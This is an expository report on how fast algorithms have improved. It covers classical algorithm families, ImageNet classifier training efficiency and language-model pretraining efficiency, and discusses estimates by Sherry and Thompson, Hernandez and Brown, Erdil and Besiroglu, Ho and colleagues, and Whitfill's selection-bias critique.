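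The measured rate of improvement also depends on the reference algorithm. Half of the trillion-fold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came when Grenander improved his own brute-force method. With his n² method as the reference, the gain at n = 1 million would be a million-fold, or about 1.4-fold a year up to 2019 instead of 1.93-fold. Many families in the survey begin with a brute-force method, so their rates include improvements that may have been easy to find.

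### The spread across families

Sherry and Thompson calculated rates for 110 of the 113 families. The other three had step formulas that they couldn't compare.

| Input size | Median annual factor | Doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 143 months | 18% |
| 1 million | 1.15 | 60 months | 30% |
| 1 billion | 1.28 | 34 months | 43% |

The median algorithm family overtakes hardware, as measured by the SPECint record, only when the input size reaches about a trillion. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, reports a 50,000-fold gain in that record from 1978 to 2017, or about 1.32-fold a year. Moore's law, at 1.41-fold a year, would be a harder standard to beat. The draft used 128 families and found the same medians, so the results don't depend much on how the researchers chose the final list.

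In the fastest-improving 14% of families, the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one didn't. In *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Gordon (2021) compares solving an exponential problem to guessing a lock's combination. Four dials with ten digits each allow 10,000 combinations, but 50 dials allow 10^50.

One such problem is choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives an example with matrices of 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4. Multiplying the first two and then the third takes 432 operations, and starting with the last two takes 280. Checking every order takes time exponential in the number of matrices, n, but later algorithms reduced this to n³ steps and then to n log n.

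Rates for these families are hard to interpret. Replacing 2^n steps with n³ at n = 1,000 cuts the count by a factor of 10^292, or about 700,000-fold a year over 50 years. Nobody would have started the 2^n computation, so no user saved that many steps; the problem became solvable, as some integer programs did. Averaging such rates with the others would give a meaningless number, which is a good reason to report the median.

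Few algorithm families improve moderately fast on small inputs. If the same 14% of families improve by more than 1,000% a year at every input size, only 4% improve faster than hardware but more slowly than 1,000% a year at n = 1,000. That share rises to 16% at n = 1 million and 29% at n = 1 billion.

### Why many families stopped improving

Many families had little room left for improvement. Liu collected lower bounds for the 113 problems, which are proofs that no algorithm can take fewer than a certain number of steps. In sorting, for example, a list of n items has n! possible orders, and each comparison between two items can at best halve the number still possible. Any method that sorts by comparison therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows as n log n. Merge sort's step count grows at the same rate, so no comparison sort can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

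She found that 64% of the families already had an optimal algorithm in this sense, and another 15% were close. These figures are somewhat generous. About 15% of the lower bounds rest on unproven conjectures. Liu also counts NP-hard problems as optimal. Fast exact methods for these problems are thought impossible, but researchers might still find faster exponential algorithms. Li and colleagues cite later work by the same group that puts the optimal share at around half. Still, a low rate of improvement in this survey often means that researchers found an optimal algorithm early, as they did for maximum subarray. Researchers improved about a third of the known families in the 1970s but only 7% in the 2010s.

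### Large steps and leading constants

The average algorithm family improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm. From 1940 to 2019, an algorithm family that took n² steps had a 0.5% chance per year of moving to n steps. Sherry and Thompson conclude that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, unlike hardware, which improved smoothly.

Grace reached the opposite conclusion, that improvements are mostly incremental and form a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace looked at the performance of working programs, which developers improve through many small changes. Sherry and Thompson count only changes in worst-case complexity, so their data would not show a solver getting 30% faster every year with the same basic method.

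Dropping the constant multipliers could also distort the rates. Suppose a new algorithm replaces n² steps with 50 n log n. At n = 1,000, the simplified formulas give a 100-fold gain, but the real gain is only twofold. A well-known case is the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 for matrix multiplication, which has a better worst-case complexity than earlier methods but constants so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation.

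To check for this problem, they counted steps from published descriptions of the algorithms, including the constants. Counting sort, for instance, has four loops over the data, so it takes 4n steps instead of n. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the gains were nearly identical with and without constants. In families that moved from exponential to polynomial time (a fixed power of n, such as n³), the constants fell by 28% on average. This is good evidence that constants don't usually grow as algorithms improve, but it is weaker evidence for the other 35% of families, because complicated algorithms may have larger constants and also be harder to count.

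### What worst-case counts miss

Users may almost never encounter an algorithm's hardest input. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n² steps to sort n items in the worst case but about n log n on average. Its worst-case complexity is no better than bubble sort's, although it is far faster in practice. Sherry and Thompson chose the worst case because authors report it most often and because an average requires assumptions about which inputs are typical.

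The same problem affects the solvers that researchers have timed directly. Mathematicians have built linear programs on which common versions of the simplex algorithm take exponentially many steps, yet commercial solvers still use it because it is fast on real models. Presolve, better code and good rules for choosing the next step made CPLEX thousands of times faster without necessarily changing any worst-case formula. Liu's list of the 113 families includes linear programming and integer factoring but not SAT or integer programming. If SAT were on the list, clause learning would not count as progress under the rule for exponential algorithms.

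The survey can therefore understate progress, because it misses gains from heuristics (rules that usually work but carry no guarantee), or overstate it, because it counts theoretical gains that nobody uses. Its rates also describe a different quantity from the machine-independent speedups measured for solvers, even when both are expressed per year.

The method also does not apply to machine learning. A language model has no exact answer to reach, and no formula gives the number of steps it needs for a given accuracy, so researchers have to estimate the computation from experiments. Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithmic improvement has mattered particularly in machine learning because its datasets are large. That is plausible for exact procedures inside a machine learning system, such as sorting or searching data, but the rates they report do not measure how much the computation needed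 to train a model has fallen.

### Approximation, memory and parallel computing

Li and colleagues examined approximate algorithms, which the original survey excludes, for 118 problems. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm takes about n³ steps for n stops and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

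Such cases are uncommon. Approximation improved the worst-case complexity of about a fifth of the problems, and 85 to 90% showed no noticeable speedup at the input sizes and error limits that Li and colleagues tested. A few showed gains of over 1,000% a year. Each yearly figure takes the ratio of the steps needed by today's best exact algorithm to those needed by today's best approximate one and spreads it over the years since the first algorithm, so it doesn't measure progress over time in the usual sense. The figures still suggest that excluding approximation misses very large gains on a few problems but would not change the median much.

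Step counts also leave out the time a processor spends waiting for data. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the working memory that algorithms need for the same 118 problems. For nearly 80% of the problems, memory use had not improved since the first algorithm. The rest often improved faster than memory chips, whose access speed has risen by about 3% a year since 2000. An algorithm that takes fewer steps can need more memory. Shamos's method for maximum subarray needed slightly more memory than the slower method before it, until Kadane's method removed the trade-off. About 17% of the problems have such a trade-off today.

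Parallel algorithms split the work among many processors. *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (Tontici, 2024) found that since the 1980s, more problems have had improvements in their parallel algorithms than in their sequential ones. According to Li and colleagues, typical speedups range from 10- or 100-fold on personal computers to about a million-fold on supercomputers. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total amount of computation, so these gains save time but don't count as algorithmic progress.

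Li and colleagues also extend their findings to machine learning, which relies on approximate answers. Few of the classical problems have approximate algorithms with guaranteed accuracy, so they expect many functions learned by neural networks to lack such guarantees too. This argument concerns reliability. It doesn't limit how quickly the computation needed for training can fall, because researchers measure that progress by a model's results on test data.

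## Image classifiers: training computation needed for a fixed accuracy

One study estimates that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell about 1.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2019. Another estimates a fall of about 2.5-fold a year over the decade to 2022. Its 95% interval, 1.4- to 8-fold, includes the first estimate, so the two are compatible. Neither estimate covers progress after 2022.

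Both studies use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million photographs for training. A classifier ranks the classes from most to least probable. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs whose correct class is ranked first, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the first five.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors in the ImageNet contest by about 11 percentage points, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Training it took five to six days on two graphics processors. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the training used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

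### Retraining later networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown first trained AlexNet for 90 passes through the training images. It reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which they used as the fixed target. They then trained 14 later networks, using public code and mostly its suggested settings, and counted the passes each one needed to match the target. The developers of another network, EfficientNet, supplied its count.

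Every network trained on the same number of images, so the comparison depends only on the passes and the operations per image. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion:

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

The table shows AlexNet and the networks that set a new efficiency record.

| Network | Year | Passes | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
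|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

A 44-fold gain over seven years is 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown report a doubling every 16 months, which rounds to the same annual rate. One of their tables counts the period as six years, which would make the gain 1.9-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over seven years, so the algorithmic gain was four times as large, or about 1.6 times as large on a logarithmic scale.

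They also multiplied the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the computation used in the largest AI experiments, which gave a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this estimate more speculative than their other findings. It assumes that the reduction in training computation measured at AlexNet's accuracy also applies to much larger training runs.

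### How an easy target affects the gain

By 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took little training. EfficientNet reached it in its fourth pass through the training data, while a larger version took 71 passes to match ResNet-50, a 2015 network with a top-5 accuracy of about 93%. When so few passes are needed, rounding to a whole pass can noticeably change the estimated gain. If EfficientNet had needed only three passes, the gain would have been 59-fold.

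Measuring the computation needed to reach an easy target also leaves out any accuracy beyond it. VGG-11, from 2014, eventually reached 86.8% in Hernandez and Brown's tests, but it used 1.4 times AlexNet's computation to get to 79.1%, so by their measure it was a step backwards. VGG-11 would reach a target of 86%, but AlexNet, which had nearly stopped improving at 79%, probably never would, so the gain in efficiency would have no finite value.

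Hernandez and Brown also tested one harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy. EfficientNet matched it about four years later with a tenth of the computation, which means efficiency doubled every 17 months. This is almost the same rate as for the easy target, but it is based on only two networks.

Their choices about training affect the result more. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, also affects the result. At first, many networks reached the target accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, just after the program had cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown then lowered the rate gradually for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.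 If the same change had halved AlexNet's computation, the 44-fold gain would fall to 22-fold, or 1.6-fold a year.

Other choices make the 44-fold estimate too low. Developers tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching 79% quickly, and the public code gave AlexNet better starting parameters than the original had. However, the calculation covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the automated search that helped to design EfficientNet.

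### Translation and games

Hernandez and Brown found faster gains on other tasks, over shorter periods:

| Task | Old and new systems | Gain | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, OpenAI Five retrained | 5-fold | 2 months |

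The first row is equivalent to a 3.9-fold gain a year. The Dota gain would compound to about 16,000-fold a year, but this shouldn't be taken as a lasting rate. Part of that gain came from training on a finished version of the game, whereas the game changed about every two weeks during the original training. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go and Dota results mostly reflect the work of single research groups. They also chose tasks on which people agreed that progress had been large, so these rates may be higher than typical.

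### Fitting a curve to published results

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* takes a different approach. Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results for more than a hundred ImageNet models, estimated how much computation each had used, and fitted this curve:

top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × ln(computation)

D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × ln(training images)

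Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Computation and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so for AlexNet both logarithms are zero. The fitted values a₁ = 0.889 and b₁ = 1.783 then give an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or about 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63%. Because the curve multiplies the two factors, extra computation can't fully make up for a shortage of data.

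The year terms represent better algorithms. One year adds a₂ = 0.159 to C, while multiplying computation by k adds 0.154 × ln k. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying computation by k = e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the curve to random resamples of their data. The mean doubling time was 8.95 months, or 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval was 4 to 25 months, or 8-fold to 1.4-fold a year. The lower limit before rounding was 3.55 months, which gives 10-fold a year. Over a decade, 1.4-fold a year compounds to 29-fold and 8-fold a year to a billion-fold.

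Their paper also puts the yearly growth of effective compute at about 101%. This is a logarithmic rate, so effective compute grows about 2.7-fold a year (e^1.01) rather than doubling. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* instead uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, and *GATE* cites the same figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later adapted the fitted curve to text.

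The interval is wide partly because the dataset is small and quite different parameter values fit it about equally well. Newer models also tended to use more computation, so the effects of time and computation are hard to separate. The year terms include anything else that improved over time, such as better tuning. The curve assumes a constant yearly rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they can't tell from their data whether progress sped up or slowed down.

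### Dividing the credit between algorithms, computation and data

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the gain in accuracy came from each source, but the answer depends on the order in which the improvements are added. Suppose an old model has an accuracy of 60%. A new algorithm alone would raise it to 72%, extra computation alone to 70%, and both together to 78%. The algorithm then accounts for 12 percentage points if it is added first and 8 if it is added second.

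- If the algorithm comes first, it adds 12 points and computation adds 6.
- If computation comes first, it adds 10 points and the algorithm adds 8.

A Shapley decomposition averages each source's contribution over all possible orders, so here it attributes 10 points to the algorithm and 8 to computation. With data as a third source, there are six orders to average over.

By this method, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. Overall, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes roughly 45% of the improvement to algorithms, 45% to computation and 10% to data. These shares don't measure how fast algorithms improved, because if developers had increased their computation faster, the algorithms' share would have been smaller even with the same algorithms.

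### Why one study found 16 months and the other nine

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that Hernandez and Brown's old, easy target made progress look slow. But their own curve gives a fast rate even for easy targets:

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

The target in the last row is almost out of reach, because accuracy in the fitted curve can't exceed σ(D), which is about 86% for AlexNet's training data in 2012. The computation needed grows without limit as the target approaches that ceiling, so a slight rise in the ceiling looks like an enormous saving. The first row matters more for the disagreement, because even at 60%, just below AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is under eight months. The easy target alone therefore can't explain why Hernandez and Brown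 found 16 months.

Retrained networks may explain some of the gap. AlexNet's better starting parameters would have lowered Hernandez and Brown's gain, and Erdil and Besiroglu left retrained models out of their data. They also suggest that their method counts gains from faster software libraries, which Hernandez and Brown's misses. That explanation is weaker because a faster library doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it could affect only the models whose computation they inferred from processor time.

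Hernandez and Brown's rate also depends on which network needed the least training computation at the end of the period. If they had stopped in 2016, when GoogLeNet still held the record, they would have found a 1.4-fold improvement a year. Stopping in 2018 would have given 1.7-fold, the same as in 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted all their models together and excluded those designed by automated search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet. The difference between the two estimates may also be due to chance, since Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

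### Later evidence from faster training

In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, Hernandez and Brown announced a public record of the most efficient models. According to an index, its repository, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), had not changed between June 2020 and January 2025. More recent results measure different things.

The price of training fell faster than the computation required. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. This fall reflects both better algorithms and cheaper hardware. They also say the nine-month halving time applies to a target of 93%, but it comes from the curve fitted to models of all accuracies.

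The AlgoPerf competition tested one part of algorithmic progress, the method for adjusting a network's parameters, by keeping the hardware, networks and target accuracies fixed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entry trained about 28% faster than the baseline on average over eight tasks. On one ImageNet task, the winning entry took 43% of the time allowed and the baseline took 91%. On another ImageNet task, only one of the competing methods reliably reached the target. The baseline doesn't represent a particular year, so these results don't give an annual rate of improvement.

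CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, has a longer series of records. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, puts the 2019 record for 94% accuracy at the equivalent of 10.4 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. The record in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, from 2026, is 1.98 seconds. That is a 5.3-fold gain in about seven years, or 1.27-fold a year, and some of it came from using the chip better. The rate is low partly because the first program in the series was already optimised for speed. The saving is larger when compared with standard training, since a fast program in Jordan's *cifar10-airbench* reaches 96% accuracy with about a tenth of the computation.

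Jordan also found that most of his improvements saved a roughly fixed number of passes rather than a fixed percentage. One change cut training from 21 passes to 18 when he added it early, and from 12.8 to 9.9 when he added it last. It saved about three passes each time, but that was 14% of the computation in the first case and 23% in the second. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore give the wrong total.

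Recent gains in accuracy on ImageNet look small. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0%, against 85.4% and 85.5% for the best earlier networks of two types with comparable computation. Half a point near the top of the scale could still mean a large reduction in the computation needed for a fixed accuracy, but calculating that reduction would require knowing how much more computation the older networks need to reach 86.0%.

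## Language models: a fitted scaling law and its error

From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. The estimate is very uncertain. Its published 90% interval runs from about 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year and doesn't account for a possible bias that could put the true rate well above or below 2.8-fold.

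The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier used the same curve-fitting approach for images. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out improvements from later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step.

### Perplexity and the three benchmarks

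A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. Suppose a model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.02 in another. The two losses are 0.69 and 3.91, their average is 2.30, and the perplexity is 10, the same as for choosing among ten equally likely tokens every time.

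Ho and colleagues chose perplexity because researchers had reported it for many years and scaling laws predict loss directly. They used three benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. They gathered results for over 400 models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. They needed each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. They excluded models that look up stored text while predicting or that learned from another model's output, since these probably scale differently. About 231 models remained, and the computation used to train them spans eight orders of magnitude.

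### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β and treat better algorithms as if they enlarged the number of parameters, N, and the quantity of training data, D. In place of the actual amounts, they use:

effective parameters = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

effective data = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are growth rates. Substituting these into the scaling law gives:

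L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

where a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. The preferred version sets E to zero because the data are too poor to estimate it. It has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but the same a, b, α and β for all three.

After fitting the equation, the researchers recover the growth rates by division: g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β. Because training computation is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by their sum. The fitted values in the first version of the paper, from March 2024, were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. They give:

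1. g_N = 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06. After one year of progress, 100 million parameters do the work of 106 million.
2. g_D = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90. After one year, a billion tokens of training data do the work of 2.46 billion.
3. The sum is 0.96, which is a gain of e^0.96, or 2.6-fold, a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

The paper reports 8.4 months. The small difference comes from rounding in the published values and from the paper's use of the median of many fits to random resamples of the data.

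In this example almost all the progress comes from using data more efficiently, but the evidence doesn't support that split. The intervals for a and b both include zero. In the resampled fits, a tends to rise when b falls, so their combined effect is much better determined than either one alone. Ho reports in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters instead. The method also can't distinguish better use of the same text from better text.

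### Eight months, with an interval that widened

The paper's second version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later in 2024. Each version reports a doubling time for the preferred equation and another that pools several equations:

| Version | Basis | Doubling time in months (interval) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred equation | 8.4 (95%: 4.5–14.3) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
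| March 2024 | Ten best fits | 7.8 (95%: 1.5–17.6) | 2.9 (1.6–256) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred equation | 6.1 (90%: 3.3–11.3) | 3.9 (2.1–12) |
| NeurIPS | Different equation types | 7.5 (90%: 1.7–22.5) | 3.0 (1.4–133) |

Both abstracts give a doubling time of about eight months, but the first gives an interval of 5 to 14 months and the second gives 2 to 22. Much of this change arises because the first abstract reports the interval for only the preferred equation, when the interval for the ten best fits was already much wider. For the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues also corrected errors in their data. They pooled a broader range of equations as well, because their ten best fits had included near-copies that differed in only one setting.

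The NeurIPS text gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval in one place and a 90% interval in another. The 90% label is probably right, because a footnote comparing the result with the first version's 95% intervals gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months. One chart also swaps the labels of the 6.1-month and 7.5-month estimates.

In 2026 Epoch AI listed the result as threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold. These limits match the NeurIPS abstract's 22 and 2 months converted to annual factors, so the interval is probably the abstract's 90% interval with a different label. Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end of their intervals and say they report it for transparency.

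### Choosing among ninety equations

The rate depends on the form of the equation as well as the data. Ho and colleagues considered 15 types of equation, each with six strengths of a penalty that pushes poorly supported values towards zero, for a total of 90 combinations. In some types, progress affects only parameters or only data. In others, each benchmark has its own rate, or the exponents α and β change over time.

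To compare the equations, the researchers fitted each one to all the models but one, predicted the loss of the missing model, and repeated this for every model. The best equation had an average squared error of 0.042, but they preferred one with an error of about 0.048 because it has fewer values to fit and gives a single rate for all three benchmarks. Equations with no progress over time had larger errors, from 0.057 to 0.064. This is fairly good evidence that something besides size and data improved, but much weaker evidence of how fast, because equations with quite different rates predict the data about equally well.

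The researchers rejected one simple equation on other grounds. It replaced N and D with total computation and gave doubling times of one to five months, but it would predict the same loss for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens as for a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens.

How researchers count training data matters too. Some models see the same text hundreds of times, and a second reading is worth less than the first. Ho and colleagues used the size of the training set, ignoring repeats, but they also refitted the preferred equation with other counts:

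| Measure of training data | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | 6.1 (2.6–14.8) | 3.9 |
| Tokens processed, including repeats | 3.0 (0.9–22.0) | 16 |
| The same, assuming one pass where unknown | 1.7 (−7.3–20.2) | 133 |
| Tokens processed, with repeats worth less | 3.4 (0.9–10.9) | 12 |
| The same, assuming one pass where unknown | 5.8 (2.4–16.4) | 4.2 |

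A negative doubling time means efficiency fell, so the middle row doesn't establish that there was any progress. Counting every repeated pass through the data in full is hard to defend, because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. But giving repeats less weight is at least as reasonable as ignoring them, and the two fits that reduce their weight differ by nearly a factor of three in annual gain.

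Other changes had smaller effects. The doubling time was 5.5 months when the equation accounted for vocabulary size, 5.4 when it included an irreducible loss, and 4.5 when it accounted for similarities between models from the same paper. All these variants of the preferred equation give shorter doubling times than the headline figure of eight months, which is the pooled estimate, rounded.

### Why time and computation are hard to separate

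As with image classifiers, language models and their training data grew in the same years that algorithms improved. In its 2024 summary of the paper, Epoch AI lists this overlap among the method's main limitations.

An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose that only data limits performance, every developer's training set grows fourfold a year, and ln L falls by 0.08 a year. More data accounts for β × ln 4 of the fall and better algorithms for the rest, b. The annual gain from algorithms is then e^(b/β):

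| β | Fall due to data | Fall due to algorithms (b) | Annual gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.011 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 3.6-fold |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 14-fold |

All four rows predict the same losses. The 90% interval for β in the NeurIPS version, 0.020 to 0.050, covers all four rows. Telling which row is right requires models with unusually large or small training sets for their year, and there are few of them. Results from before 2017 are sparse, and many papers leave out basic facts such as the number of parameters. When Ho and colleagues excluded transformers, the design behind most current language models, they lost nearly half their data, and the 90% interval for the doubling time became −11.7 to 8.0 months.

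Changes in testing can also look like better algorithms. In one experiment, splitting words into smaller parts cut the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged model by about 30%. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed quantity of training data lowered a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so either change would look like more than three years of progress. They expect such effects to be mostly noise or one-off jumps, and argue that testing methods couldn't plausibly have changed enough to produce a 10% fall every year. Their argument reasonably supports the claim that algorithms improved, but the estimated rate could still be moderately wrong.

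### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues say that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have. They got this figure by extending the fitted rate, a doubling every 7.5 months, over nine years. That makes 14.4 doublings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The preferred equation's doubling time of 6.1 months would instead give about 210,000, and the first version's 8.4 months about 7,400. With the limits in the NeurIPS abstract, 22 and 2 months, the total would be 30-fold or about 10^16-fold.

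No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues say this isn't surprising, since early researchers probably never trained language models with very large amounts of computation. Observing a 22,000-fold gain directly would require a recent model to match an old one with 1/22,000 of the computation, and few old models used enough computation to make that possible.

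Ho and colleagues also made some direct comparisons over shorter periods, fitting a line to the computation used by later models that matched a given model's perplexity. In the NeurIPS version, the computation needed to match a model called Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and the computation needed to match another called ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. These are gains of 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year, both slower than the headline estimate. The first version had found halving times of 5.9 to 14.9 months, depending on the reference model. They don't rely on these results because each line rests on a handful of models.

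Extending the rate over nine years also assumes that it holds at every scale. Some improvements may stop helping as models grow, and others may help only large models. Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let very small models match much larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a gain of only about 7.9-fold in small-scale experiments.

It also isn't clear whether the rate was steady. Ho and colleagues compared doubling times before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always somewhat faster afterwards, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they had too little data to detect a modest change.

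The transformer, introduced in 2017, accounts for a sizeable part of the estimated total. At the scale of the largest models of 2024, it gave an estimated 9.6-fold gain (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. The Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding about how to divide computation between model size and data, gave an estimated 1.25- to 1.6-fold gain. The estimate in the paper's first version was 1.75- to 4-fold.

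Physical computation grew more than algorithmic efficiency, by about a million-fold according to the paper. (The six-month doubling time it cites would give about 260,000-fold over nine years.) Multiplying a million by the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a 22 billion-fold increase in effective compute. The researchers used a Shapley decomposition to attribute 5 to 40% of the performance gains to algorithms and the rest to larger models and more data.

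### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

Wide intervals allow for noise in the data and, to some extent, for the choice of equation. They don't allow for developers choosing their computation according to how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the estimated rate in either direction. The argument has five steps:

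1. Ho and colleagues model algorithmic quality as a function of the year alone. In reality, some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year.
2. The dataset doesn't record these differences.
3. Developers can judge their algorithms from small experiments before they decide how much data and computation to use. Unusually good algorithms may therefore go with unusually large or small training runs.
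4. If so, the fitted equation credits some of the effect of algorithmic quality to data, or the reverse, and the estimate of β is wrong.
5. The rate of progress is b/β, so an error in β carries over to the rate.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the third is plausible. The direction of the bias depends on how developers behave. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because both require strong engineering. The fit would then attribute too much improvement to data, making β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without a very large training set, and so may not use one. Better algorithms would then coincide with less data, and the estimated rate would be too high.

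Whitfill works out the bias for the simpler case in which only data limits performance. In a large sample, the fit returns:

estimated β = β × (1 + q)

estimated b = b − β × g × q

Here g is the yearly growth of ln D, and q is the covariance between ln D and a developer's unrecorded algorithmic advantage, divided by the variance in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. A positive q raises β and lowers b, so the estimated rate is too low, while a negative q does the opposite. If developers all scale up at nearly the same pace, little of this variance remains, and even slight selection can produce a large bias. The overlap between time and computation thus makes this problem worse too.

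To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, β = 0.37 and a true growth rate of 45% a year. He then varied the correlation between dataset size and the unrecorded advantage, with 1,000 runs for each value. The growth rates are logarithmic, so the table converts them:

| Correlation | Estimated growth rate | Annual factor | Doubling time |
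|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.18 | 50 months |
| 0 (no bias) | 45% | 1.57 | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.53 | 9 months |

With a correlation of −0.5, a true doubling time of 18 months would appear to be nine months, which is close to the published estimate. The size of the bias depends on how much developers' algorithms differ within a year. Whitfill had to assume a value for this variation, and he warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously.

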